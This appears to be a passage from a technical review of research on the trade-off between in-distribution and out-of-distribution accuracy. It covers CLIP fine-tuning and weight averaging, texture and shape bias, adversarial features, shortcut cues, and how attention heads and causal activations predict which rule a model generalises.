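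These results support the weaker claim that keeping the representation as a whole close to the zero-shot one protects robustness. They also show that ID accuracy can rise substantially with little change to the representation. The L2 model's CKA with the zero-shot model rounds to 1.00, but its ID accuracy is 14.5 points higher. Much of that gain probably comes from the last layer, since training that layer alone raised ID accuracy to about 80% in Wortsman and colleagues' experiments.

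By varying the strength of their penalty, Morelli and colleagues produced models that trade ID accuracy for OOD accuracy. From the weakest setting to the strongest, ID accuracy fell from 83.2% to 82.5%, while accuracy on ImageNet-R rose from 77.8% to 78.9%. But they report the feature measurements at only one strength. Measuring feature overlap at the others would directly test whether features change along this trade-off, and the low FVU suggests that the SAE would still work for those models.

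### Outlier features and the number of concepts

Crabbé and colleagues looked for general properties of the representation that distinguish robust models from others. They compared 39 models, including 16 robust zero-shot CLIP models, their fine-tuned versions, and networks trained from scratch on ImageNet. They measured effective robustness, which is how much a model's OOD accuracy exceeds the value predicted from its ID accuracy. The prediction comes from a line fitted to models trained on ImageNet, similar to the line of Miller and colleagues.

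Many of the robust models had outlier features, meaning a few components of the representation that were far larger than the rest. To detect them, Crabbé and colleagues used kurtosis, the average over components i of

((hᵢ − μ)/σ)⁴

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the components of the representation h. The fourth power makes the result very sensitive to extreme values. Normally distributed components give a kurtosis of 3. Most of the robust zero-shot models were well above 3, while the non-robust models were close to it.

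High kurtosis is a sign of robustness in this set of models, but a model with low kurtosis can also be robust. Fine-tuning CoCa, another model trained on images and text, lowered its kurtosis from 12.0 to 3.6, but it kept 14 of its 24 points of effective robustness. Crabbé and colleagues suggest that outlier features and robustness both result from large, diverse pretraining data. If so, adding outlier features to a model would not make it robust.

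They also counted the concepts that each model encodes, using labelled images of 1,197 objects, scenes, textures, colours and other properties. They counted a concept as encoded if the position of images along one of the directions that the last layer uses identified it with an average precision of at least 0.9. Zero-shot CLIP models encoded more concepts than their fine-tuned versions or the networks trained from scratch. Between 77 and 105 concepts, depending on the architecture, appeared only in the zero-shot model.

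The loss of concepts may not explain why fine-tuning makes models less robust, because some CLIP models trained only on ImageNet images with their original captions were also rich in concepts but not robust. One had an ID accuracy of 25% and an OOD accuracy of 9%, while a CLIP model with the same architecture and a more diverse training set had 36% and 27%. When the captions also included tags, the model encoded barely more concepts than a network trained without text. Crabbé and colleagues conclude that the number of concepts depends mainly on the kind of text used in training.

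The count may also miss concepts that the fine-tuned model still represents, because fine-tuning changes the last layer and therefore the directions that the test examines. A concept that was readable from one direction before fine-tuning may be spread over several afterwards. The test would then no longer count it, even if a probe that used the whole representation could still find it.

For the CLIP models from OpenAI and those trained on the LAION datasets, kurtosis, the number of concepts and effective robustness all fell gradually along the WiSE-FT path as α rose from 0 to 1. In the middle of the path, where ID and OOD accuracy trade off, the models with better OOD accuracy therefore encode more concepts.

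However, the number of encoded concepts also falls along the first part of the path, where OOD accuracy rises. For ViT-B/16, OOD accuracy rises by 5.4 points between α = 0 and α = 0.40 in Wortsman and colleagues' results. The concept count therefore seems to reflect how far a model has moved from the zero-shot model, and cannot by itself explain OOD accuracy.

### Does averaging restore core features or dilute spurious ones?

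*Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) reports that WiSE-FT's averaged model correctly classified many OOD images that both the zero-shot and fine-tuned models misclassified. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, these images outnumbered the averaged model's net gain in correct classifications over the better of the two. Averaging must therefore do more than choose between the two models' answers. The paper's explanation of WiSE-FT differs from one natural reading, which is that fine-tuning damages general features and averaging restores them.

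They illustrate this with two models that classify dogs, cows and camels. Both use the animal's shape, but one also uses the background and the other also uses the fur. For a dog with brown, camel-like fur standing on grass, where cows usually stand, the models might give the following scores.

| Model | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
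| Average of the two | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The models make different mistakes, and their average is correct. Lin and colleagues conclude that using a greater variety of spurious features can make a model more robust, because each feature then has less influence.

Their theory makes this precise for three classes. A model has c core features and s spurious ones, all equally strong. In the ID data, every feature points to the correct class. In the OOD data, each spurious feature has a probability p of losing its connection with the label and pointing to a class at random. OOD accuracy then increases with

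t = ((1 − p)s + c) / √s

Averaging the outputs of two models that share no spurious features adds their values of c and of s. With p = 0.9 and 5 core and 20 spurious features per model, t is 1.57 for each model and 2.21 for the average. But if the second model has 20 spurious features and no core ones, t is only 1.42 for the average, so the first model does better alone. In this example, adding spurious features helps only because the second model also contributes core evidence.

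Both models can have the same core features, such as the animal's shape in the example. Averaging adds up the effects of these shared features, while each spurious feature comes from only one model and counts for half as much in comparison. Diluting the spurious features is therefore the same as giving the core ones more relative weight. The disagreement is over whether fine-tuning destroyed core features. If it did, averaging has to restore them, but in Lin and colleagues' account, neither model needs to have lost any.

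Their most direct evidence comes from artificial images of handwritten digits with 32 coloured patches, each of which predicted the digit perfectly in training. Two networks trained from different seeds learned to use different subsets of the patches. When each patch lost its connection with the digit 70% of the time, the networks scored 71.1% and 71.8%, and averaging their outputs gave 78.6%. Averaging barely helped when there was only one colour cue, which both networks learned. This is good evidence that combining different shortcuts can improve robustness, but it doesn't compare models that trade ID accuracy for OOD accuracy, because the two networks were trained in the same way and all the models in the theory have an ID accuracy close to 100%.

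For CLIP, the evidence is weaker. Lin and colleagues show heat maps in which the zero-shot and fine-tuned models respond to different parts of an image, and the averaged model responds to more of those parts. The maps don't show whether the parts are core or spurious. Images that only the averaged model classifies correctly don't show this either, because averaging could also give the correct answer if the two models used different core features, each too weak alone.

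Lin and colleagues also show that some of the lost robustness is a matter of scale. The fine-tuned model is overconfident on unfamiliar images, so it has too much influence when averaged with the pretrained model. On ImageNet-A, it gave its chosen class an average probability of over 70% but was right only 37% of the time. They therefore fine-tuned with two methods that reduce overconfidence, mixing pairs of training images and softening the labels, before averaging as usual. OOD accuracy rose from 63.0% to 64.9%, while ID accuracy barely changed (81.6% against 81.7%). Dividing the weights of the ordinary fine-tuned model by a constant before averaging gave nearly the same improvement, even though this adds no features to either model and only changes how much the fine-tuned one contributes.

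## Which visual features go with robustness?

Crabbé and colleagues counted the concepts in CLIP models, but the count did not show which concepts made a model robust. Other researchers have chosen specific features, such as an object's shape, its texture or a watermark, and tested what happens when one changes.

### Texture and shape

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They measured shape bias, which is the share of answers that matched the shape, out of all answers that matched either the shape or the texture. It was 95.9% for people and 22.1% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

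Geirhos and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, which gives each photograph the style of a random painting, so that texture no longer predicts the class. Its shape bias was 81%. It scored 60.2% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, against 76.1% for the standard network, but did better on almost every kind of distorted image except blurred ones. If ImageNet is the ID data and distorted images are the OOD data, this network trades ID accuracy for OOD accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues attributed its robustness to its use of shape.

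But the stylised images could have made the network robust by some means other than shape bias. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues trained networks on different combinations of natural images, edges and stylisation (*Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, 2021). Stylisation was essential for high robustness to corruptions such as noise and blur, but shape bias did not clearly correlate with robustness. They concluded that the variety of styles produces the robustness and that shape bias is a by-product. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) likewise cites a training method that raises shape bias without improving robustness to corruptions.

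*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes that the texture bias exists. In the conflict images, the texture also fills the background and includes colours and pieces of outline. The human participants chose their answers from silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one kind of feature at a time in 800 ordinary photographs. They disrupted shape by cutting each image into a grid of squares and shuffling the squares, using a 3-by-3 grid for global shape and a 6-by-6 grid for local shape. They weakened texture by smoothing the image, and removed colour by converting it to greyscale. The table shows the percentage of the original accuracy that remained.

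| Observer | Accuracy on originals | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.9% | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 95.4% | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 93.1% | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 93.6% | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

These results do not contradict the low shape bias, because shape bias measures how a network chooses between conflicting cues, not how well it does when one is missing. Suppose a network gives 0.6 points to the class indicated by texture and 0.4 to the class indicated by shape. It classifies every cat with elephant skin as an elephant, so its shape bias is zero. If the texture is removed, "cat" still gets 0.4 points and the other classes get none, so accuracy doesn't fall. The better guide to OOD data is therefore a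 conflict test if the texture is misleading and a suppression test if it is missing.

The suppression test also removes more shape than texture. Burgert and colleagues found that smoothing leaves about half of the texture in an image, while the 6-by-6 shuffle leaves less than a fifth of the shape. A network could lose more accuracy from the shuffle simply because the shuffle does more damage. The shuffle also creates new edges between the squares, which may lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to shape.

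The ResNet-50 with basic training is more accurate than the other ResNet-50 on the original photographs and less accurate on the shuffled images. Burgert and colleagues chose most of the photographs because a ResNet-50 classified them confidently, so accuracy on the originals is a poor measure of ID accuracy, and this result is only weak evidence of a trade-off.

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) criticises the shape-bias ratio because it doesn't measure how well a network recognises either cue. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same ratio as one that recognises 80% and 20%. Kim and colleagues made separate shape and texture images and measured how highly a network ranked the correct class for each. Among 32 ResNet-50s trained in different ways, those that made more use of both cues had higher ID accuracy. This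 is a correlation, and the paper does not relate cue use to OOD accuracy.

### Predictive but fragile features

Adversarial examples are images with tiny changes chosen to make a classifier fail. Adversarial training tries to prevent these failures by minimising the loss after the worst allowed change δ:

min over θ of E[max over δ of L(θ; x + δ, y)]

Attacks might be limited to changing each pixel by at most ε. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that, on full datasets, training against attacks with a larger ε lowered accuracy on unaltered images. Raising ε therefore trades ID accuracy for accuracy under attack.

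Their theoretical example shows how features could cause this. The label y is +1 or −1, and one robust feature equals y 95% of the time. There are also many fragile features, each with a mean of ηy and a variance of 1. If there are 10,000 of them and η is 0.03, the sign of each one matches y only 51% of the time. Their average has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches y 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can change the average's mean to −0.03y, so its sign matches y only 0.1% of the time. The same shift is too small to flip the robust feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature scores 95% with or without the attack.

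No classifier can have both the higher standard accuracy and good accuracy under attack. In 5% of ordinary examples, the robust feature is wrong and only the fragile features indicate the correct label. After the attack, an example whose robust feature is right looks just like an ordinary example from that 5% with the opposite label, so a classifier that gets one right must get the other wrong. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy gets at most 1% of ordinary examples wrong, which is a fifth of the 5%. Under attack, it therefore gets at most a fifth of the other 95% right, which limits its accuracy to 19%.

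Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether real images contain such features. They call a feature f useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if some correlation remains after the worst allowed change:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Their best-known experiment relabels the training data:

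1. Train an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. Assign each training image a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that sends every image of one class to the same other class.
3. Change the image slightly until the classifier predicts the target class.
4. Label the changed image with the target class. To a person, it looks like an almost untouched image with the wrong label.
5. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

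The new network scored 63.3% with random targets and 43.7% with the fixed rule, compared with 10% for guessing. With random targets, a small part of the accuracy could come from visible features that the changes slightly strengthened. That can't explain the accuracy under the fixed rule, where the visible features consistently point to the wrong class. A network that had learned only those features would get nearly every test image wrong.

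In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built training images that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. A network trained on these images in the ordinary way was substantially robust to attacks. When they built the images from a standard network's features instead, the trained network had good standard accuracy but almost no robustness. The training method was the same in both cases, so the difference is evidence that the features in the data affect robustness.

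Some adversarial examples do not rely on fragile features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that use these features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of weights.

An adversarial attack is also an extreme kind of shift, because the attacker chooses the change separately for each image and always works against the classifier's weights. In the example with 10,000 fragile features, shifting them all by 0.06 in the harmful direction moves their average by six standard deviations. If each shift had a random sign, the average would typically move by only 0.06 standard deviations, and accuracy would hardly change. Natural shifts are usually less targeted at a particular classifier, but they can be far larger than the attacker's limit, as when a new background completely changes thousands of pixels. A lake behind a bird is a robust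 feature in the adversarial sense, since tiny changes can't hide it, but on Waterbirds it is spurious, and adversarial training does not teach a network to ignore it.

Images reconstructed from a model's features can show what adversarial training changes. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) started from a plain grey image and adjusted its pixels until its CLIP representation resembled that of a chosen photograph. The result looked like noise when they used a standard CLIP model, but was a recognisable picture with the right content when they used an adversarially trained one. The robust model's representation therefore depends more on features people can see. The standard model may still represent visible features, but patterns meaningless to people can produce a similar representation.

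Adversarial training usually lowers standard accuracy, but it did not on the main task, which is to predict which of two images people find more similar to a third. For one CLIP model, it raised accuracy from 85.1% to 91.1% on unaltered images and from 0% to 71.8% under attack. The fragile features that help classify objects may be of little use for predicting human similarity judgements.

### Exchanging one shortcut for another

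A model that stops using one shortcut may depend more on another. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* with UrbanCars, a dataset for classifying cars as urban, such as sedans, or country, such as trucks. Each training image also has a background and an extra object, for example an alley and a fire hydrant. The background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time, independently of each other.

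The table shows how many points accuracy drops from its in-distribution level when one cue is unusual for the type of car. It also shows the accuracy when both cues are unusual.

| Training method | ID accuracy | Loss, unusual background | Loss, unusual object | Accuracy, both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 28.4% |
| Group DRO, background labels | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 39.5% |
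| Group DRO, object labels | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 40.8% |
| Mixup | 98.3% | 12.6 | 9.3 | 36.5% |
| SD | 97.3% | 15.0 | 3.6 | 61.2% |
| CF+F | 96.8% | 16.0 | −0.4 | 77.4% |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | 2.1 | 2.7 | 90.8% |

When group DRO had labels only for the background, it reduced the accuracy drop from unusual backgrounds but more than doubled the drop from unusual objects. Labels for the object had the opposite effect. A researcher who tested only unusual backgrounds would conclude that switching from ERM to group DRO with background labels trades 1.6 points of ID accuracy for 9.5 points of OOD accuracy. But the same switch lowers both ID accuracy and accuracy on unusual objects.

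Li and colleagues tested 14 methods that don't use shortcut labels in training. The last four rows show the methods that form the frontier between ID accuracy and accuracy when both cues are unusual. Mixup blends pairs of training images, SD is a form of regularisation, and CF+F alters the shortcut cues in the training images. Last Layer Ensemble, Li and colleagues' own method, trains a separate last layer for each kind of altered image and combines their outputs.

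From Mixup to CF+F, reliance on the object disappears, while reliance on the background rises slightly. Only Last Layer Ensemble relies little on either. So models along this frontier rely on different features, but they don't steadily reduce their use of all shortcuts. The evidence is behavioural, so it doesn't show whether CF+F's network still represents the object. The difference in ID accuracy between the last two methods is also too small to be meaningful.

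A model can lose more accuracy when a cue is misleading without giving that cue more weight. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) proves this for linear models. Suppose the car adds 1.5 to the score for the correct answer, and the background and object add 1 and 2 when they match the car, or −1 and −2 when they don't. With a usual background and an unusual object, the score is 1.5 + 1 − 2 = 0.5, so the prediction is correct. If training removes the weight on the background, which had partly offset the misleading object, the score falls to −0.5 and the prediction is wrong, although the weight on the object hasn't changed. In Alavi's model, removing a shortcut can harm some groups in this way but never lowers worst-group accuracy. The UrbanCars results for group DRO fit this pattern, but they don't show whether the weight on the other cue also grew.

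Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet itself, where many training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese. Adding a similar watermark to every test image lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. When they retrained only the last layer on images with randomly added watermarks, the drop in accuracy shrank from 25.4 points to 5.8, and ID accuracy fell by less than 0.1 points. The network already had the features it needed to resist the watermark, so retraining only had to reweight them.

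There is weaker evidence that fixing one ImageNet shortcut worsens another. The watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 30 points before the last layer was retrained on stylised images and by 36 points afterwards. ImageNet has only 50 test images per class, so this six-point difference amounts to three images.

### Stain colour in tumour images

Camelyon17 has a clearly measured trade-off and an obvious candidate for a spurious feature, which is how the tissue was stained. Laboratories stain tissue before photographing it because it is nearly transparent. *WILDS* (2020), the benchmark collection that includes this version of Camelyon17, cites earlier work suggesting that staining is the main difference between hospitals in similar datasets.

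However, colour also carries information about the disease. *Beyond Morphology* (2026) explains that the nuclei of cancer cells tend to contain more DNA and so absorb more of one of the dyes. The same colour measurement can therefore reflect both the disease and how the laboratory stained the tissue. Converting the images to greyscale would remove some of the core signal along with the spurious one. Burgert and colleagues found that greyscale images greatly reduced accuracy on most of their medical datasets. This shows that the models relied on colour, but not whether they relied on differences caused by disease or by staining.

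*Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023) shows that average colour differs between tumour and normal patches in the Camelyon17 training hospitals, so a classifier could use a colour threshold to tell them apart. It also shows that the mix of cancer stages differs between hospitals, which changes how the cells look. A classifier that ignored staining could therefore still do worse at a new hospital.

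Networks represent where a slide came from. *Biased data, biased AI* used the features of two networks to predict which of more than 140 institutions had supplied each slide in another cancer collection. The predictions were right 70% of the time with a network pretrained on non-medical images, and over 86% of the time with one trained to classify cancers. This shows that the features contain information about the source, but not that a tumour classifier relies on it.

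Teney and colleagues measured the accuracies of their Camelyon17 classifiers but did not identify the features behind them. There seems to be no published study that does so along this frontier, though one could easily be missed in the large literature on tissue images. A test would be fairly simple because the classifiers trained on one network differ only in their last layer. Researchers could give the same patches the staining style of each hospital and record how much each classifier's output changes. If staining causes the trade-off, the outputs of classifiers with higher ID accuracy should change more.

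### Intervention or correlation?

Interventions on several visual features have made networks more robust, but each intervention helps with a specific kind of shift. Removing fragile features from the training data makes a network more robust to tiny worst-case changes to an image. Training on images with altered watermarks makes it more robust to watermarks. A network that relies less on the background may still fail to recognize a car when a different object appears beside it.

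The evidence linking shape to robustness is only correlational. Training on stylised images improves robustness, but it changes more than the use of shape, and shape bias does not reliably predict robustness. CLIP's human-like pattern in the suppression tests is also only correlational evidence, since CLIP differs from the other networks in training data, objective and often architecture. The evidence on staining in Camelyon17 shows that colour could help a classifier on the training hospitals, but it does not yet link a model's reliance on colour to its position on the frontier.

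## Can a model's internals reveal its strategy before it meets unfamiliar data?

Researchers usually find out which features a model relies on by testing it on data where the candidate strategies disagree, but often nobody has such data until the model is in use. An alternative is to examine how the model processes familiar inputs and predict from that how it will treat unfamiliar ones. The 270 small transformers that Li and colleagues trained to classify strings of brackets are well suited to testing this idea. The training labels fit both a counting rule and a nesting rule, and every model reached at least 99% ID accuracy, so the models can be compared at nearly equal ID accuracy.

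### Two rules and a leftover

The two rules give different results for the string "()))((". The depth at each position is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing brackets so far.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | ( | ) | ) | ) | ( | ( |
| Depth | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

The counting rule checks only the final depth, which is 0, so it accepts the string. The nesting rule also requires that the depth never fall below 0, so it rejects the string. The OOD test set contains 1,000 such strings, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are nested incorrectly. Li and colleagues count a rejection as correct, so a model scores 0% if it follows the counting rule and 100% if it follows the nesting rule.

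Grouping the models by their answers to these strings produced three clusters. One had an OOD accuracy near 0%, and another had high OOD accuracy. The third contained 18 models that scored about 55% and gave nearly identical answers. These models accepted a string if its first symbol was an opening bracket, and about 55% of the OOD strings begin with a closing bracket.

The models can't have been using this heuristic on ID data. Every valid training string begins with an opening bracket, but so do half of the invalid ones, so the heuristic would be only 75% accurate there. Li and colleagues suggest that the heuristic comes from a circuit that forms early in training, which the model later suppresses, but only on familiar strings. All 18 models had a single layer and were trained without weight decay, which penalises large weights and tends to remove components that a network doesn't need.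 One-layer models trained with weight decay all ended up with the counting rule, though many seem to have used the heuristic earlier in training.

The number of layers strongly affected which rule a model learned. One-layer models never learned the nesting rule, only 2% of two-layer models scored below 20% on the OOD strings, and three-layer models varied greatly. Each combination of settings has 15 models, from five sets of initial weights and three orders of the training examples, so researchers can compare models that differ in only one of the two. These two random factors had similar effects, and changing just one could move OOD accuracy by more than 90 points. *"Twin Studies" of Factors in OOD Generalization* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) had proposed using the natural variation in such a population of models to study what determines generalisation.

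### Attention heads that track depth

The models give their answer at a marker after the last bracket, so Li and colleagues examined how much weight, a(j), each attention head gives there to information from position j. A head favours negative depth on a string if there is a threshold t above 0 such that

a(j) ≥ t exactly when d(j) < 0

where d(j) is the depth at position j. For example, weights of 0.02, 0.03, 0.25, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.05 on the string above would meet this condition with t = 0.2. A head can also favour the other positions, with the condition reversed. It counts as a hierarchical head if it does one or the other on at least 80% of the strings that contain both negative and non-negative depths.

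Most hierarchical heads are of two types. A negative-depth detector always attends more to positions where the depth is below zero. A sign-matching head does this only if the string also ends below zero, and otherwise attends more to the other positions. On "()))((", which ends at depth 0, a negative-depth detector would attend more to positions 3 to 5, and a sign-matching head to positions 1, 2 and 6. Of the models with hierarchical heads on ID data, 81% had only the sign-matching type.

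In the ID data, every string whose depth goes below zero also has unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could reject it by counting alone. The labels therefore don't require a model to track depth on these strings, so if it does, that is a sign of how it works.

### How well the heads predict the rule

Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head on ID data rejected more than half of the OOD strings. Of all the models that rejected more than half, 68% had such a head. The 96% is weaker evidence than it seems, because two-layer models rarely follow the counting rule anyway. But the heads also helped predict OOD accuracy among models with the same number of layers and the same weight decay. In every such group where OOD accuracy varied widely, the median for models without hierarchical heads was no higher than the bottom quartile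 for models with them.

Li and colleagues also tested the predictors on models they had not used for fitting. The table gives the AUC for identifying models in the nesting cluster; guessing would give 0.5.

| Information used | New models, familiar settings | New models, unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| Layers, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Hierarchical head on ID data | 0.85 | 0.73 |
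| General attention statistics on ID data | 0.88 | 0.75 |

When similar models were available for comparison, knowing how a model was built helped predict its strategy more than examining its internals did. But for a new combination of layers and weight decay, that knowledge was almost useless, while the attention patterns still helped.

The general statistics include where a head's attention is centred and how much of it falls on the last tenth of the string. They predict OOD behaviour about as well as the hierarchical heads do, although nobody designed them with nesting in mind. However, fitting a predictor to these statistics requires other models whose OOD behaviour is already known.

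### Predictive heads that work against the rule

If hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule, removing their influence should make a model follow it less. Li and colleagues tested this by making every head in a model attend equally to all earlier positions. This ablation lowered ID accuracy by only 0.5% on average, but it changed OOD accuracy substantially, sometimes raising it and sometimes lowering it.

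Models whose heads acted as negative-depth detectors on the OOD strings became less accurate on those strings, as expected. Models whose heads acted as sign-matching heads became more accurate, even though both types were about equally associated with the nesting rule. This may be because every OOD string ends at depth 0, so a sign-matching head attends to the positions where nothing is wrong, drawing attention away from the violations.

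A model can still apply the nesting rule after this ablation because the rule doesn't need selective attention. Suppose opening brackets count as 1 and closing brackets as −1, and the first layer averages the values up to each position. For "()))((" the averages are 1, 0, −1/3, −1/2, −1/5 and 0. The first layer can mark the three negative averages, and the second can average the marks. Any result above zero means the string is not properly nested. A single layer with uniform attention would have only the last average, which is enough for the counting rule but not for the nesting rule.

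The surprising result applies to heads that Li and colleagues classified by their behaviour on OOD strings. When they used ID strings instead, ablation tended to lower OOD accuracy for both types of head. A quarter of the heads that matched signs on ID strings became negative-depth detectors on OOD strings, which may explain part of the difference. So the heads a researcher could identify in advance generally do not counteract the rule they predict. The ablation also changes all the heads at once, so other heads may contribute to its effect, although ablating one head at a time gave weaker results in the same direction.

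The effects of ablation on ID and OOD accuracy had a correlation of only 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that a model may have backup circuits that compensate for the ablated component on familiar strings but fail on unfamiliar ones. An ablation that doesn't change ID accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a component doesn't matter.

### How training data decides the rule

As a second test, consider the models that Qin and colleagues trained to turn some statements into questions and copy others unchanged. The copied sentences determined whether the models learned to move the first auxiliary verb or the one in the main clause. When all the copied sentences had a clause between the subject and its verb, models strongly favoured the main-clause rule. Replacing 1% of them with simpler sentences made this outcome much less likely. When 99% were simpler, models reliably moved the first auxiliary.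 When all of them were simpler, models learned neither rule, and their OOD accuracy was about 25%, no better than guessing.

The variety of the copied sentences also mattered. Qin and colleagues measured this variety by counting distinct grammatical structures, ignoring word choice. All the copied sentences in these experiments had the interrupting clause.

- With fewer than 5 structures, training was stable but produced no general rule. Models trained on a single structure applied the main-clause rule to similar sentences and guessed on dissimilar ones.
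- With 5 to 20 structures, OOD accuracy often rose and fell throughout training, and different seeds gave different results.
- With 50 or more, models reliably learned the main-clause rule.

To measure instability, Qin and colleagues recorded OOD accuracy every 2,000 training steps and averaged the size of the changes:

TV = (1/|T|) Σ |Accₜ − Accₜ₋₁|

where T is the set of recorded steps. A run that alternates between 20% and 80% has a TV of 0.6, while a run that stays at either level has a TV of 0. ID accuracy was stable in all these runs, so it gave no warning of the swings.

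Li and colleagues trained 79 models by this procedure, with the same architecture and essentially only the random seed varied, and looked for an attention head that predicts which rule a model follows on OOD sentences. They counted a head if it attended from the marker that requests a question to the main clause's auxiliary verb with a weight above 0.2 on at least 80% of ID sentences. Of the 79 models, 59 had such a head in their first three layers. The reported precision and recall imply that about 45 of these 59 favoured the main-clause rule on OOD sentences, compared with about 8 of the other 20. The head is therefore a useful but unreliable predictor, with an AUC of 0.76.

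Ablating these heads changed average OOD accuracy by less than one percentage point and left ID accuracy at 100%. The sign-matching result from the bracket models did not recur, but a head could again predict a rule without any evidence that the model needed the head.

### Distinct strategies or matters of degree?

Li and colleagues conclude from their clusters that following a rule is all or nothing. Other work with many random seeds suggests the same. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models trained on addition with different seeds split into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group when tested on new lengths. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied language models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten seeds for each size. Abilities appeared abruptly, at unpredictable points in training, when a model learned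 the core attention patterns for the task.

But the bracket models don't divide so neatly. Of the 270 models, 66 accepted every OOD string, as the counting rule requires, but only three rejected every one, and another 25 rejected at least 90%. Only 53% settled at an OOD accuracy below 20% or above 80% during training. The three clusters come from t-SNE, which draws complex data in two dimensions and can make groups look more separate than they are. Many of Qin and colleagues' unstable runs also ended with intermediate scores.

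An intermediate score doesn't by itself show that a model mixes two rules. The models that got 55% on the bracket strings scored between counting and nesting, but their individual answers showed that they used a third rule. The rules may be distinct even though models differ in how consistently they apply them.

Models that follow the same rule also don't always use the same internal mechanism. In a position paper on the science of AI training, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) cite the bracket study as evidence that clusters of behaviour correspond to different internal mechanisms. This correspondence is only statistical, since about a third of the deeper models that mostly followed the nesting rule had no hierarchical head.

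### Predicting a language model's errors

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, studied how well the activations of a single language model show whether its answer to a given prompt is correct. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their best method checks whether the answer came from the mechanism that the model normally uses. For the task of naming the country a city is in, it works like this:

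1. Take familiar prompts that the model answers correctly, and find the part of its activations that carries the country. Copying this part from a prompt about Tokyo into one about Lima should change the answer from Peru to Japan.
2. Give the model a new prompt and copy the same part of its activations into several of the familiar prompts.
3. Calculate the share of those prompts whose answer now matches the model's answer to the new prompt. A high share predicts that the answer is correct.

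Suppose the new prompt begins with two examples of cities in Suriname, and the model says that Lima is in Suriname. If it was only repeating the examples, the copied activations may still encode "Peru", in which case the answers won't match and the method will correctly predict an error.

Huang and colleagues compared this method with the model's own confidence and with ordinary probes trained to tell correct answers from wrong ones. The OOD prompts differed from the ID prompts in a way that should not affect the answer. The table shows one such difference for each of the five tasks, then the AUC on ID and OOD prompts.

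| Task and change | Confidence | Probe at end of prompt | Copied activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? New currency sign | 0.79, 0.63 | 0.96, 0.63 | 0.91, 0.86 |
| Which name appears only once? Chinese names | 0.94, 0.77 | 0.82, 0.61 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Which country is a city in? Examples from one country | 0.80, 0.69 | 0.90, 0.86 | 0.91, 0.93 |
| Multiple-choice questions, misleading extra option | 0.81, 0.77 | 0.80, 0.69 | 0.79, 0.81 |
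| Refusing to discuss Harry Potter, reworded request | 0.68, 0.74 | 0.94, 0.65 | 0.92, 0.77 |

On in-distribution prompts, the probe often matched or outperformed copying activations. On out-of-distribution prompts, the probe's performance fell much more than copying's, and copying was the best method for eight of the ten changes. One exception was a test with longer passages from the Harry Potter books, where using the model's confidence in the words of its answer scored 0.93 and copying scored 0.86.

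The copying method differs from the probe both in using causally relevant activations and in how it uses them. A fairer test of the activations is to train the same kind of probe on causal variables and on background activations. In that test, the causal variables did better for seven of the ten OOD changes but worse for a reworded version of the task about names (0.67 against 0.75). So causal relevance usually helps, but some of the improvement comes from the copying procedure.

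A causal role isn't enough either. Huang and colleagues found activations in some earlier layers that strongly affected the answer but predicted errors poorly. They suggest the model computes these activations easily whether or not its final answer is right.

### Where the two studies disagree

Huang and colleagues argue that only features a model uses can reliably signal its behaviour. Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, had already concluded nearly the opposite from the bracket models, that observation alone can predict OOD behaviour. The heads in the question-forming models conflict most clearly with Huang and colleagues' claim, because they predict the rule but ablating them has almost no effect. Even this conflict is uncertain, since backup circuits could hide the effect of removing a head that the model does use.

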